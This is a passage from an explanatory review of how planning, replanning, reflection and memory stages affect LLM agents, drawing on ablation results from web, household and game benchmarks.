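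Aghzal and colleagues also compared plans in ordinary language with plans in PDDL, a formal planning language that states what each action requires and what it changes. The human plans averaged 3.0 subgoals, the PDDL plans 4.4 and the ordinary-language plans 5.5. The ordinary-language plans missed 4.2% of the human steps, and 29.4% of their own steps had no match in the human plans. For the PDDL plans, these figures were 2.2% and 15.4%. The PDDL plans also worked almost as well as the human plans when the agent carried them out, so a better planner could do little to improve this agent's results.

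Replanning helped agents complete more subgoals and tasks, although Gemini gained little. When a check found that the agent had repeatedly failed to reach a subgoal, the model received the history and either saved the old plan or started again. The agent could replan only once per task. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts replanning gives the agent, rather than from the new plans.

The new plans matched the human plans less well than the old ones did. In the PDDL plans, the share of missing human steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because a model that saves the old plan is prompted to list only the remaining steps, so completed ones would count as missing. A plan written after exploration can also be more useful because it fits the site better, even if it looks less like what an expert would write in advance.

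Language models judged the subgoals and the final results. In samples of 50, Aghzal and colleagues agreed with 82% of the judgements on subgoals and 86% on whole tasks. The exact success rates are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size are unlikely to make an actor that rarely fails appear to fail often.

These findings seem to contradict Plan-and-Act, where better planning raised success a great deal and more training data for the actor did little. One reason may be that the two teams divide planning from execution differently. The human plans in Aghzal and colleagues' experiment averaged three subgoals for about seven actions, so the actor still had to work out how to reach each subgoal. In one Plan-and-Act example, the plan has five steps and the actor takes five actions. A planner that works in this much detail does some of what Aghzal and colleagues count as execution.

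### Plans for long web chores

Planning should help more on tasks that require an agent to keep track of many pages. In *WEBDART*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) designed an agent for such tasks and tested it mainly on WebChoreArena, which uses the same websites as WebArena but sets longer chores. One chore is to find the three most-reviewed home audio products that cost between $1,000 and $9,999.

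WebDART divides such a task into three parts without any fine-tuning. First, the agent visits the pages that may contain the information. It then picks out the relevant pages and turns them into records, here with each product's price and number of reviews. Finally, it writes and runs Python code to filter and rank the records. If the task ends in an action, such as posting on a forum, the agent returns to the website to carry it out.

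Because the site may not have a price filter, the initial plan is to visit every listing page and apply the price limit in code. Before each action, the model checks whether the page allows a better plan. If it finds a price filter, it can change the plan and skip the irrelevant products.

The division into parts raised success with all three base models:

| Base model | Best other agent | WebDART |
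|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 10.8% | 19.3% |

With GPT-5, WebDART's lead was 13.7 points on the shopping site but only 1.5 on the code-hosting site. On ordinary WebArena tasks, where it skipped the division, WebDART solved 48.1% with GPT-4o, close to AgentOccam's 46.6%.

These gains come from Python as well as the plan. WebDART can calculate and sort in code, while an agent that only browses has to keep running totals in its context. A single-prompt agent with the same code tool would be a better comparison.

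The test of replanning is cleaner because both versions have the same three parts. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Website | Solved with a fixed plan | Solved with replanning | Average navigation steps, fixed | Average navigation steps, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.8% | 26.5% | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Forum | 19.8% | 20.9% | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Shop management | 12.9% | 13.6% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
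| Code hosting | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23.3 | 21.2 |

Replanning made a large difference only on the shopping site, where it cut the number of steps by almost half. That may not reduce the total computation, because the model also has to consider revising its plan before each action.

Many of the useful revisions came from new opportunities rather than from failures. In one task, the agent had to count a user's posts in each forum. It planned to go through every forum, then noticed that the user's profile page linked to a list of all their posts. The original plan would not have caused an error, so a trigger that reacts only to failed subgoals might never have fired. In another task, the agent found a menu that raised the number of products per page from 12 to 36.

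### How often should an agent replan?

Replanning before every action can make an agent worse at long games. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan every one, two, four or more steps, or never. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter and 100 times in a game about finding a path through a partly hidden network. In both games, the agent did best when it replanned at an intermediate frequency. They saw the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a set of text adventures.

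Paglieri and colleagues describe the trade-off mathematically. If $c_t$ is the agent's context at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its current plan and $p_t$ is a possible new one, the benefit of replanning is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right],$$

where $V$ is the total future reward the agent can expect under a plan. The average covers the new plans that the model might write. Replanning is worthwhile when this benefit exceeds the cost of the extra tokens, the delay and the instability that a change of plan can cause. They model the instability as

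$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f \cdot (1 - \bar{Q}),$$

where $f$ is how often the agent replans, $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and $k$ is a constant. Under this formula, frequent replanning does no harm if the plans are perfect, but becomes more harmful as they get worse. A player who plans to fetch water, then wood, then water again may get neither.

This could explain why replanning after every action helped Plan-and-Act, whose planner had trained on thousands of plans, but hurt an untrained model in Crafter. Web tasks are also much shorter, so the agent has fewer chances to change its plan. This explanation is tentative because Paglieri and colleagues did not measure $\bar{Q}$ or the instability cost directly. Their best evidence for instability is that backtracking in the network game was most frequent in the agent that always planned. Longer prompts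 may have added to the problem.

Telling models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because they often planned every time or not at all. A gate like AgentKit's might be more reliable than a general instruction, but Paglieri and colleagues did not test one. Their agent also writes the plan and the action in a single output, so a separate planner might work best at a different frequency.

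They trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan. It first learned from 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. Training on both the plans and the actions worked better than training on the same actions with the plans removed. Reinforcement learning then improved the planning agent further, and that agent stayed ahead of one trained without plans. But when they used reinforcement learning without the first stage, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't. As with Plan-and-Act, adding plans helped only after suitable training.

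In Crafter, the trained small model slightly outscored the untrained large one, with a reward of 0.387 against 0.379, while producing 85% fewer tokens. It also needed explicit plans less over time. When training penalised plan length more heavily, the agent wrote fewer plans with little loss of performance, which suggests it had learned to act sensibly without writing its reasoning down.

### When a plan misleads

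Another Crafter experiment shows how much a plan's quality depends on what the planner knows. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) combined a planner made of language-model prompts with an actor that is not a language model. The actor learns the game by reinforcement learning and receives the plan as a list of numbers that represents the plan's meaning. It gets a small extra reward the first time it completes each subgoal in a plan.

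The planner relies on a graph of dependencies between the game's subgoals, which a language model extracted from Hafner's paper and part of the game's code. For example, a wooden sword requires both wood and a table, while either a wooden or a stone sword is enough to fight a zombie.

Three prompts use this information. The first proposes three plans with three subgoals each. The second, a critic, checks the plans' requirements, ranks them and decides whether the best plan needs changes. If it does, the third, a refiner, writes the final version. Fan and colleagues call the first prompt the "actor", although it never acts in the game. The agent makes a new plan every 100 steps, or sooner if it completes all three subgoals.

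After a million steps of training, the main results were:

| Version | Crafter score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 17.6% | 11.1 |
| Refiner always runs | 16.7% | 10.6 |
| One prompt with all the game knowledge | 15.4% | 10.4 |
| No language-model planner | 14.9% | 10.2 |
| Random choice among the three plans | 14.0% | 9.9 |
| No critic | 13.9% | 10.1 |
| No subgoal graph or facts about objects | 13.1% | 9.7 |

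The full planner did best. Versions without knowledge of the game, without a critic, or with a random choice of plan each scored below an actor with no planner. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the result for the actor without a planner comes from an earlier study. The results still fit the pattern on WebArena-Lite, where plans that did not suit the websites worked poorly.

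Extra stages could also spoil a good plan. In one case, the best proposal was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe, and the critic rated every step feasible. The refiner ran anyway and changed the plan to collecting stone, placing a furnace and making the pickaxe, which left out the table that the pickaxe requires. Letting the critic skip the refiner avoids some of these errors, but the critic makes mistakes too. In another game, it ranked a plan first and approved it unchanged, even though it had just rated two of the three subgoals infeasible because there was no table.

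A separate planning stage is most likely to help when the task is long, the planner has reliable knowledge of the environment, and the actor can carry out the steps but struggles to choose them. It is riskier when the plan depends on pages or objects the agent has not seen, especially if the actor tends to follow the plan even when it conflicts with what the actor observes. In such cases, a short plan with a clear rule for revising it is safer than a detailed plan for the whole task.

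You can test whether an agent needs a better planner by giving it a few human-written plans. When Paglieri and colleagues did this in Crafter, their trained agent collected diamonds, which it had never done without human plans, so its own plans had been limiting it. In Aghzal and colleagues' web experiments, the agent still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks with human plans, so improving the actor would have helped more than improving the planner.

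## When does a reflection stage correct mistakes?

A reflection stage is most likely to correct a mistake when its prompt contains information the agent lacked when it made the mistake, such as the result of a test or the fact that the screen did not change. Without new information, a model usually approves its first answer, and it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### One cold apple

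*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed ALFWorld attempt in which the agent has to heat an apple and put it on a dining table. The apple gets hot only if the agent uses the game's heating command at the microwave. The agent carries the apple there but instead opens the microwave, puts the apple in, closes the door, and later takes the apple out and puts it on the table. The apple is still cold, and the agent runs out of steps without ever using the heating command.

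A designer could add a reflection stage at three different times.

A critique happens before the agent acts. When the agent proposes opening the microwave, the critique prompt contains that proposal, along with the observation and list of commands the agent had. The model might identify the heating command. But if it incorrectly predicts that closing the door heats the apple, it will probably approve the proposal.

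A check of the last action compares the observations before and after it. Opening the microwave passes because the door did open. The check can catch the mistake only after the agent closes the door, expecting a hot apple, and the game reports no heating.

The model writes a lesson after the whole attempt has failed, when the prompt can include every step and the outcome. In this example, it wrote that the agent should use the heating command immediately, without opening the microwave first. The lesson is too late to fix the failed attempt, but it can help with the next one.

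Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, built a household robot that reflects before an action, straight after it and again with hindsight, and retrains its models on these reflections as it works. They point out that judging an action beforehand relies on imagination, so a plausible action can score well and then fail physically. A check straight after the action can come too early. For example, putting an object in a convenient compartment looks like a success until it turns out to block the only space for a larger object. The robot therefore re-evaluates older actions at milestones such as leaving a room, or after repeated failures. AgentKit's Crafter agent similarly checks its last action and reviews its last 25 steps.

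### Two methods from 2023 and a dispute

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the current draft and $M$ is a call to the model, each round consists of

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t),$$

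where $f_t$ is the feedback, each $p$ is a prompt and $\|$ joins pieces of text. Across seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and speeding up code, this raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. On mathematics, the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback there was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

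*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent learn from whole attempts. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflection stage writes a lesson for the actor's next prompt. On ALFWorld, a simple rule made the agent stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. The game then restarted with the last three lessons in the prompt. The agent eventually solved 130 of the 134 tasks, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than that of a ReAct agent that could also restart but received no lessons.

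A reflection can help the agent even when it misdiagnoses the mistake. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, where the lamp stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. It reflected that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and then switched on the lamp. The reflection helped because it recorded where the lamp was, although it wrongly blamed the order of the steps.

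Reflexion did not work on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four trials on 100 shopping requests because the agent was not improving and its lessons were unhelpful. They suggest that shopping requires more varied searches than the agent tried, whereas ALFWorld shows the agent which actions are possible.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then challenged the idea that models can correct their own reasoning. Some earlier experiments had used the right answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, with at most two rounds of revision:

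| Model and test | First answer | Revised without the right answers | Revised until right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

If the model revises only its wrong answers and stops once an answer is correct, revision can only raise the score. On a multiple-choice test like the common-sense one, even random second guesses would raise it. When GPT-3.5 could also revise its correct answers, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

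This objection applies to Reflexion's question-answering experiments, where the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference. It applies less to Reflexion on ALFWorld, because the game itself signals when a task is complete.

Huang and colleagues also found that a critique can compensate for a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task requires the model to write a sentence that includes a long list of concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put clearer instructions in the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Before adding a critique stage, a designer should therefore check whether the critique's instructions belong in the action prompt.

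Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and argues that the result depends on the task. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues for self-criticism in block-stacking plans, where a model can check each move against explicit preconditions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself over several turns. SCoRe's results do not imply that a model without this training will correct itself when a pipeline includes a reflection prompt.

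### Why the judge needs new information

In a programming experiment by Shinn and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse when it reflected without evidence. It solved 60% of 50 difficult Rust problems in one attempt, 52% when it reflected without running any tests, and 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. Without tests, the model had no way to check whether its program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits. Running the tests without a written reflection gave 60%, which suggests that the reflection helped too. But the 52% and 68% results each differ from 60% by only four problems.

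Poor tests can mislead the agent. On one set of Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed tests the model wrote were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, compared with 80% for a single attempt. On another set, only about 1% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%.

When the same model chooses an action and reviews it using the same observation, the review is likely to share the false assumption that caused the mistake. A second call may still catch a slip, such as an overlooked command. But if the false assumption is that closing the microwave heats the apple, the model can write a long, coherent critique without addressing it, whereas the game's response can contradict it.

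Several recent studies have found that reflections mostly confirm what came before. *First Try Matters* (2025) analyses models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections kept the existing answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The first figure includes cases where the existing answer was already right, so the second is better evidence that these reflections rarely corrected mistakes.

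Structured reflection prompts can also fail to produce a real check. In a small pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen model had to check its state, assumptions and direction. On household tasks from ALFRED, every reflection was boilerplate saying that there were no contradictions and that the model was on track and should continue. Across 60 problems of various kinds, the reflections changed the model's course once, from one wrong answer to another. A Llama model never changed course.

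Other models do change their answers, but their performance gets worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people who revised their answers on a subjective film-rating task improved by 17.8%, while every language model declined by 5.1% to 29.2%. The effects on two objective tasks were smaller and mixed. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI research assistants, found that with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a critic at the end of an analysis improved weak answers but made stronger ones worse.

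A model that judges a whole attempt still tends to approve it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of agents operating websites, computers and robots. The models too often accepted what the agents had done, even with extra computation. The paper's remedy is to have the model first write down its expectations, then judge the attempt against them. For the apple, the model might write that the game must report it as hot.

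A critic can also look for evidence itself. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic that has read-only access to a copy of the environment and must check the live state of the app before giving a verdict. The critic can therefore find facts that the agent has missed or misremembered.

### Judging what the last action changed

Checking the last action has shown more promise because the prompt includes that action's result. *MobileUse* (2025) tests this kind of check on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in Android phone apps. The check raised the share of tasks solved from 49.5% to 55.2%. Adding two more reflection stages, one covering recent steps and the other the whole task, raised it to 58.6%.

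Running the action check only on demand then raised success to 61.6%. The gain came from easy tasks, where success rose from 70.5% to 78.7%, probably because unnecessary checks had been disrupting actions that were already correct. Success on medium and hard tasks fell by almost three points each.

*Q-Reflector* (2026) shows the kind of error that these checks catch best. A phone agent trying to lower the screen brightness scrolls down a list to find the display settings. The list does not move, but the agent repeats the same gesture from step 3 to step 9. With the check, a model first writes down the expected effect (new content should appear), then compares the screenshots and reports that the screen looks unchanged.

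The trained checker judged about 82% of 1,082 actions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge ten in a row correctly only about 14% of the time. A false alarm can make an agent undo a good action, so a pipeline needs a careful rule for responding to the check. The checker can also judge an action correctly and still miss a bad plan, as it would when the agent successfully opens the microwave.

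### A lesson, or just another attempt?

An agent that fails may succeed on a second attempt without learning anything, so Reflexion's results combine the effect of the lessons with the effect of trying again. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model with Reflexion solved 66.1% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt, 76.0% in two and 80.7% in three. Part of this rise would probably have happened without the lessons.

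Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, separated the two effects. Every version of an agent shared the same first attempt. If it failed, one version tried again with no memory of the failure and another used Reflexion, with up to six attempts in total. They tested three models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retries | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retries | WebShop, Reflexion |
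|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons. The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano is probably too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the poor WebShop result from 2023 does not hold for every model. But with GLM-4.7-FlashX, the lessons did not help on either test.

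Bai and colleagues also returned to ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini. After six attempts, the agent had solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always received its lessons and 74.6% when it never did, a difference of two tasks. However, the lessons changed which tasks it solved. It solved 15 only with them and 13 only without them. An incomplete explanation of a failure can keep an agent using the wrong approach when it might have tried another in a fresh attempt.

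Randomly hiding the lessons for a quarter of the later attempts raised success to 81.3%. Averaged over all six attempts, success was 7.1 percentage points higher than in the version without lessons (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3). Occasionally hiding the lessons may therefore help.

Bai and colleagues propose a more deliberate version, in which the model lists several possible strategies and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one WebShop task, the agent had selected the right shade of foundation but bought the wrong product. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to finding another product, two to rechecking the current one's options and none to repeating the purchase, and the next attempt succeeded. This method beat plain retries in all six comparisons, although the gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

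Reflection helps more when the feedback identifies the problem. *DecompGym* (2026) tests models on designing algorithms for optimisation problems. After 119 failed first attempts, one retry succeeded in 94 cases with reflection and 67 when starting afresh. The feedback often described a specific defect, such as an unproven claim that a solution was optimal. GPT-6 Luna was told only that its result had missed the target after most of its failures, and it solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it. Reflection's overall advantage also shrank with more attempts, from 27 problems after one retry to 7 after ten attempts.

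Reflection by itself often fails to identify the cause of a mistake. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), it raised every model's pass rate on an open-ended task, but about 85% of the reflection attempts repeated the original type of failure. In *BenchTrace* (2026), reflections made an agent more likely to avoid the same failure later only if they detected the failure, found the faulty step and diagnosed the cause. Finding the faulty step without the right diagnosis was associated with worse results.

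### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Many lessons are useless or harmful, so Yin and colleagues test each one before storing it. After an attempt, their system, Anchor, has a model select up to five important decisions, label each as one to repeat or one to correct, and write a short lesson for it. The code then returns to the saved prompt for each decision and calculates the probabilities of the available actions with and without the lesson. This requires no new actions in the game.

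The first test is whether the lesson changes the probabilities enough. If $P$ is the distribution without the lesson and $P'$ is the distribution with it, the size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar{P}) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, \bar{P}), \qquad \bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P').$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. $J$ is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no actions in common. $J$ must be at least 0.05 bits for a lesson that supports a good decision and at least 0.12 bits for one that corrects a bad decision. Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues examined on ALFWorld had almost no effect.

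The second test is whether the change goes in the right direction. A lesson that supports a good action has to make that action the most likely one and raise its probability by at least 0.04. A lesson that corrects a bad action has to lower that action's probability by at least 0.10 or make another action the most likely.

The lesson about the apple passed both tests. It reduced the probability of opening the microwave from 0.935 to 0.005 and raised that of heating the apple from 0.060 to 0.988. In another task, the agent had correctly gone to a desk with an alarm clock on it. One lesson said that the agent was already at the desk when it was still in the middle of the room. This lesson reduced the probability of going to the desk from 0.835 to 0.148, and Anchor rejected it because the effect, though large, was in the wrong direction.

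Yin and colleagues built up the memory on 200 ALFWorld tasks and then tested it on others with Qwen3.5-27B:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 61.19% |
| All lessons kept | 73.38% |
| Size test only | 74.88% |
| Both tests, only corrections | 83.83% |
| Both tests, only lessons from good decisions | 86.82% |
| Full system | 96.27% |

The size test added only 1.5 points, while the direction test added another 21.4. The full system also stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept them all. These results are good evidence that choosing which lessons to keep can matter more than collecting them.

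Anchor's advantage over other reflection methods is smaller than its 35-point lead over ReAct. Reflexion solved 91.79% of tasks with the same model, 4.5 points below Anchor. The evaluation covers 402 tasks, three times the usual 134, and the number of tasks of each type is also divisible by three, so it may consist of three runs of the usual games. In that case, Anchor solved about six more games per run than Reflexion.

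The methods' scores differ more clearly on WebShop. With Qwen3.5-27B, the mean score was 45.97 for ReAct, 48.18 for Reflexion and 73.50 for Anchor. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, Reflexion lowered the score from 41.77 to 25.24.

Anchor's two tests check whether a lesson moves the agent towards what the same model considered right in hindsight, not whether the lesson is true. That judgement has some outside support because the model knows how the attempt ended. The designers also guide it through the prompt for selecting important decisions, which includes a hand-written rule that heating tasks do not involve opening or closing the microwave, so the apple lesson did not come from the failure alone. On ALFWorld, the tests also compare only the first token of each action, typically the verb, so they don't distinguish taking an apple from taking a mug.

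### Help from a mentor

If an agent lacks a fact, another source can supply it. In Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FISRF*, an agent records useful experience and lessons from failures, and it can also ask a "mentor" for guidance. The mentor is a language model with a knowledge base drawn from successful examples outside the test. To decide when to ask, the code estimates how difficult the mistake is to correct:

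$$DC_t = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{goal}} + r_{\text{item}}}{2}.$$

Here $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the share of subgoals completed in attempt $t$ and $r_{\text{item}}$ is the share of necessary items reached. The agent asks for help if $DC_t$ exceeds 0.5 after the first attempt. After later attempts, it asks if the relative improvement,

$$MI_t = \frac{DC_{t-1} - DC_t}{1 - DC_{t-1}},$$

is 50% or less.

Suppose the apple task has three subgoals (take, heat and place) and the agent completes all but the heating. If it has reached the apple, microwave and table, $DC_t$ is about 0.17, and the agent does not ask for help. If it makes the same mistake again, the improvement is zero and it consults the mentor. The formula measures how much of the task remains, so it can underestimate a mistake that affects only one subgoal but comes from a persistent false belief.

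Liang and colleagues removed each source of information in turn on the 134 ALFWorld tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved | Range of reflection lengths (tokens) | Tokens per recovered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 253 | 370.5 |
| No useful experience | 87.3% | 198 | 487.3 |
| No failure lessons | 88.8% | 208 | 472.5 |
| No mentor | 82.9% | 272 | 550.7 |

The drops in success of 7.9%, 6.3% and 12.6% reported in the text are relative changes. The table shows drops of 7.5, 6.0 and 11.9 percentage points. Removing the mentor reduced the relative variation in reflection length but widened the range of lengths from 253 to 272 tokens. Both are measures of flexibility, so the wider range contradicts the claim in the text that removing any part makes reflection less flexible. Neither measure shows whether the reflections were better.

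The mentor contributes most to FISRF's success rate. The ablation figures match the runs with Gemini 2.5, where ReAct with repeated attempts solved 83.6% of the tasks and Reflexion solved 85.1%. Without its mentor, FISRF did no better than either method. Liang and colleagues did not test ReAct with the mentor's knowledge base, so the gain may come largely from the extra knowledge, with reflection as one way to deliver it.

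## Do the benefits of the stages add up?

The benefits of the stages usually don't add up. How much a stage helps depends on the other stages, the base model and the environment. In one set of experiments, adding a memory more than tripled an agent's earnings with one base model but reduced them with another. Most of the ablations described so far can't show these dependencies, because they remove one component at a time from a finished system.

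### The missing fourth result

Suppose an agent with a planner and a memory solves 50% of its tasks. Without the planner it solves 40%, and without the memory 35%. The ablation puts the planner's contribution at 10 points and the memory's at 15, so it is tempting to credit the pair with 25. But that depends on a version that the ablation leaves out, the agent with neither component. Here are three invented possibilities:

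| Neither | Planner only | Memory only | Both | Gain from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 34% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 16 | +9 |
| 10% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40 | −15 |

If $y$ is the success rate, the interaction is

$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{planner}} - y_{\text{memory}} + y_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is how much more the planner adds with the memory than without it. In the second row, the planner adds 1 point to a plain agent but 10 to an agent with a memory, so the two components depend on each other. In the third row, it adds 25 points to a plain agent but only 10 to an agent with a memory, so the two components largely do the same job. The ablation gives identical results in all three cases.

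The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit. It averages a component's gain over every order in which a designer could add the components. The planner's Shapley value is 5.5 points in the second row and 17.5 in the third. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies this method to planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and finds that reflection contributes little. This average is fairer than measuring the effect of removing one component, but it doesn't show how much reflection would add to a particular scaffold.

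### Memory and reflection on science tasks

In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) ran all four versions. Their agent plays ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks. A small, fast model proposes actions, and a larger one plans when the small one gets stuck. The memory holds short records of earlier episodes, including 60 warm-up episodes that don't count towards the score. The reflection module combines code that blocks any action the game doesn't currently allow with a critic prompt that runs when the agent stops making progress.

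| Task length | Neither | Memory only | Reflection only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 57.7 | 66.4 | 81.5 | 80.1 | −10.1 |
| Medium | 45.2 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 | −0.7 |
| Long | 50.9 | 47.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | +3.2 |
| All tasks | 51.7 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 64.6 | −1.9 |

Overall, the memory added 2.2 points to the plain agent and 0.3 to the agent with reflection. The small interaction in the last row combines two larger ones that partly cancel out. On short tasks, the memory helped a good deal by itself but didn't help when reflection was also used. On long tasks, the memory made the plain agent worse, but adding reflection removed this effect.

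The full system may not have been the best. Dos Santos and Oliveira report an average of 64.3 for reflection alone, but the 30 task scores they list for it average 64.7, which would put it just ahead of the full system.

Much of the gain credited to reflection probably came from the rule check, since the code blocked about 20 actions per episode while the critic ran only 1.35 times on average. This is an inference, because the two parts were always switched on together. When dos Santos and Oliveira let the critic run up to six times per episode instead of three, the score fell from 64.3 to 53.0, barely above the plain agent's, even though the rule check was still working.

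### All 32 combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B answered 22% of questions correctly with tool use alone, 33% with tool use and reflection, and 43% with structured reasoning added to those two. With all five components, accuracy fell to 24%.

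The figures don't support Liu's conclusion that designers can't find the best combination by adding one component at a time. Liu argues that on this test the search would stop at tool use, but adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy by 11 points, so the search would have continued and could have reached the best combination.

The interactions also shrink with more data. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several articles, adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered the score by about 7 points, but adding both lowered it by only 1. The combined effect was therefore about 13 points better than the sum of the separate effects, but this interaction averaged only 4.5 points over ten samples of questions.

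A statistical model that adds up a fixed effect for each component explains 92% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores, which is a serious argument that interactions hardly matter. But tool use alone explains about 86%, partly because the tool instructions also tell the language model how to submit an answer. The fixed effects of the other four components account for only about 40% of the variance that tool use leaves unexplained. The rest is some mixture of interaction and noise.

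These results are only indirect evidence about pipelines because Liu's components were paragraphs in one system prompt, and crowding in a single prompt is one of the problems that separate stages are supposed to solve. The effect also disappeared with a stronger model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 on HotpotQA with tool use alone and 0.398 with all the components.

### AgentSpec

AgentSpec is the most extensive attempt to study these interactions in agents that act over many steps. Chen and colleagues divided an agent into five modules with fixed formats for what passes between them. At step $t$, with task description $d$, observation $o_t$ and history $h_{<t}$, the agent computes

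$$u_t = \mathcal{P}(d, o_t), \quad m_t = \mathcal{M}(h_{<t}), \quad r_t = \mathcal{R}(u_t, m_t), \quad \hat{r}_t = \mathcal{F}(r_t).$$

Perception $\mathcal{P}$ puts the observation into a standard form, memory $\mathcal{M}$ retrieves relevant history, reasoning $\mathcal{R}$ proposes a decision and reflection $\mathcal{F}$ revises it. The action module then turns $\hat{r}_t$ into a command.

Chen and colleagues tested combinations on DeliveryBench, seven ALFRED chores, ten puzzles from MiniGrid (a simple grid world) and ten object searches in RoboTHOR's simulated rooms. The base models included GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters.

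The best-known result is from DeliveryBench with GPT-5 mini. The basic memory keeps a rolling record of recent steps, and MemoryBank adds summaries and general lessons. Replacing only the basic memory with MemoryBank raised ReAct's hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 dollars. The same change raised hourly profit from 6.18 to 26.78 dollars for Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan and then follows it. Plain chain-of-thought reasoning gained less, and less regularly, from better memories.

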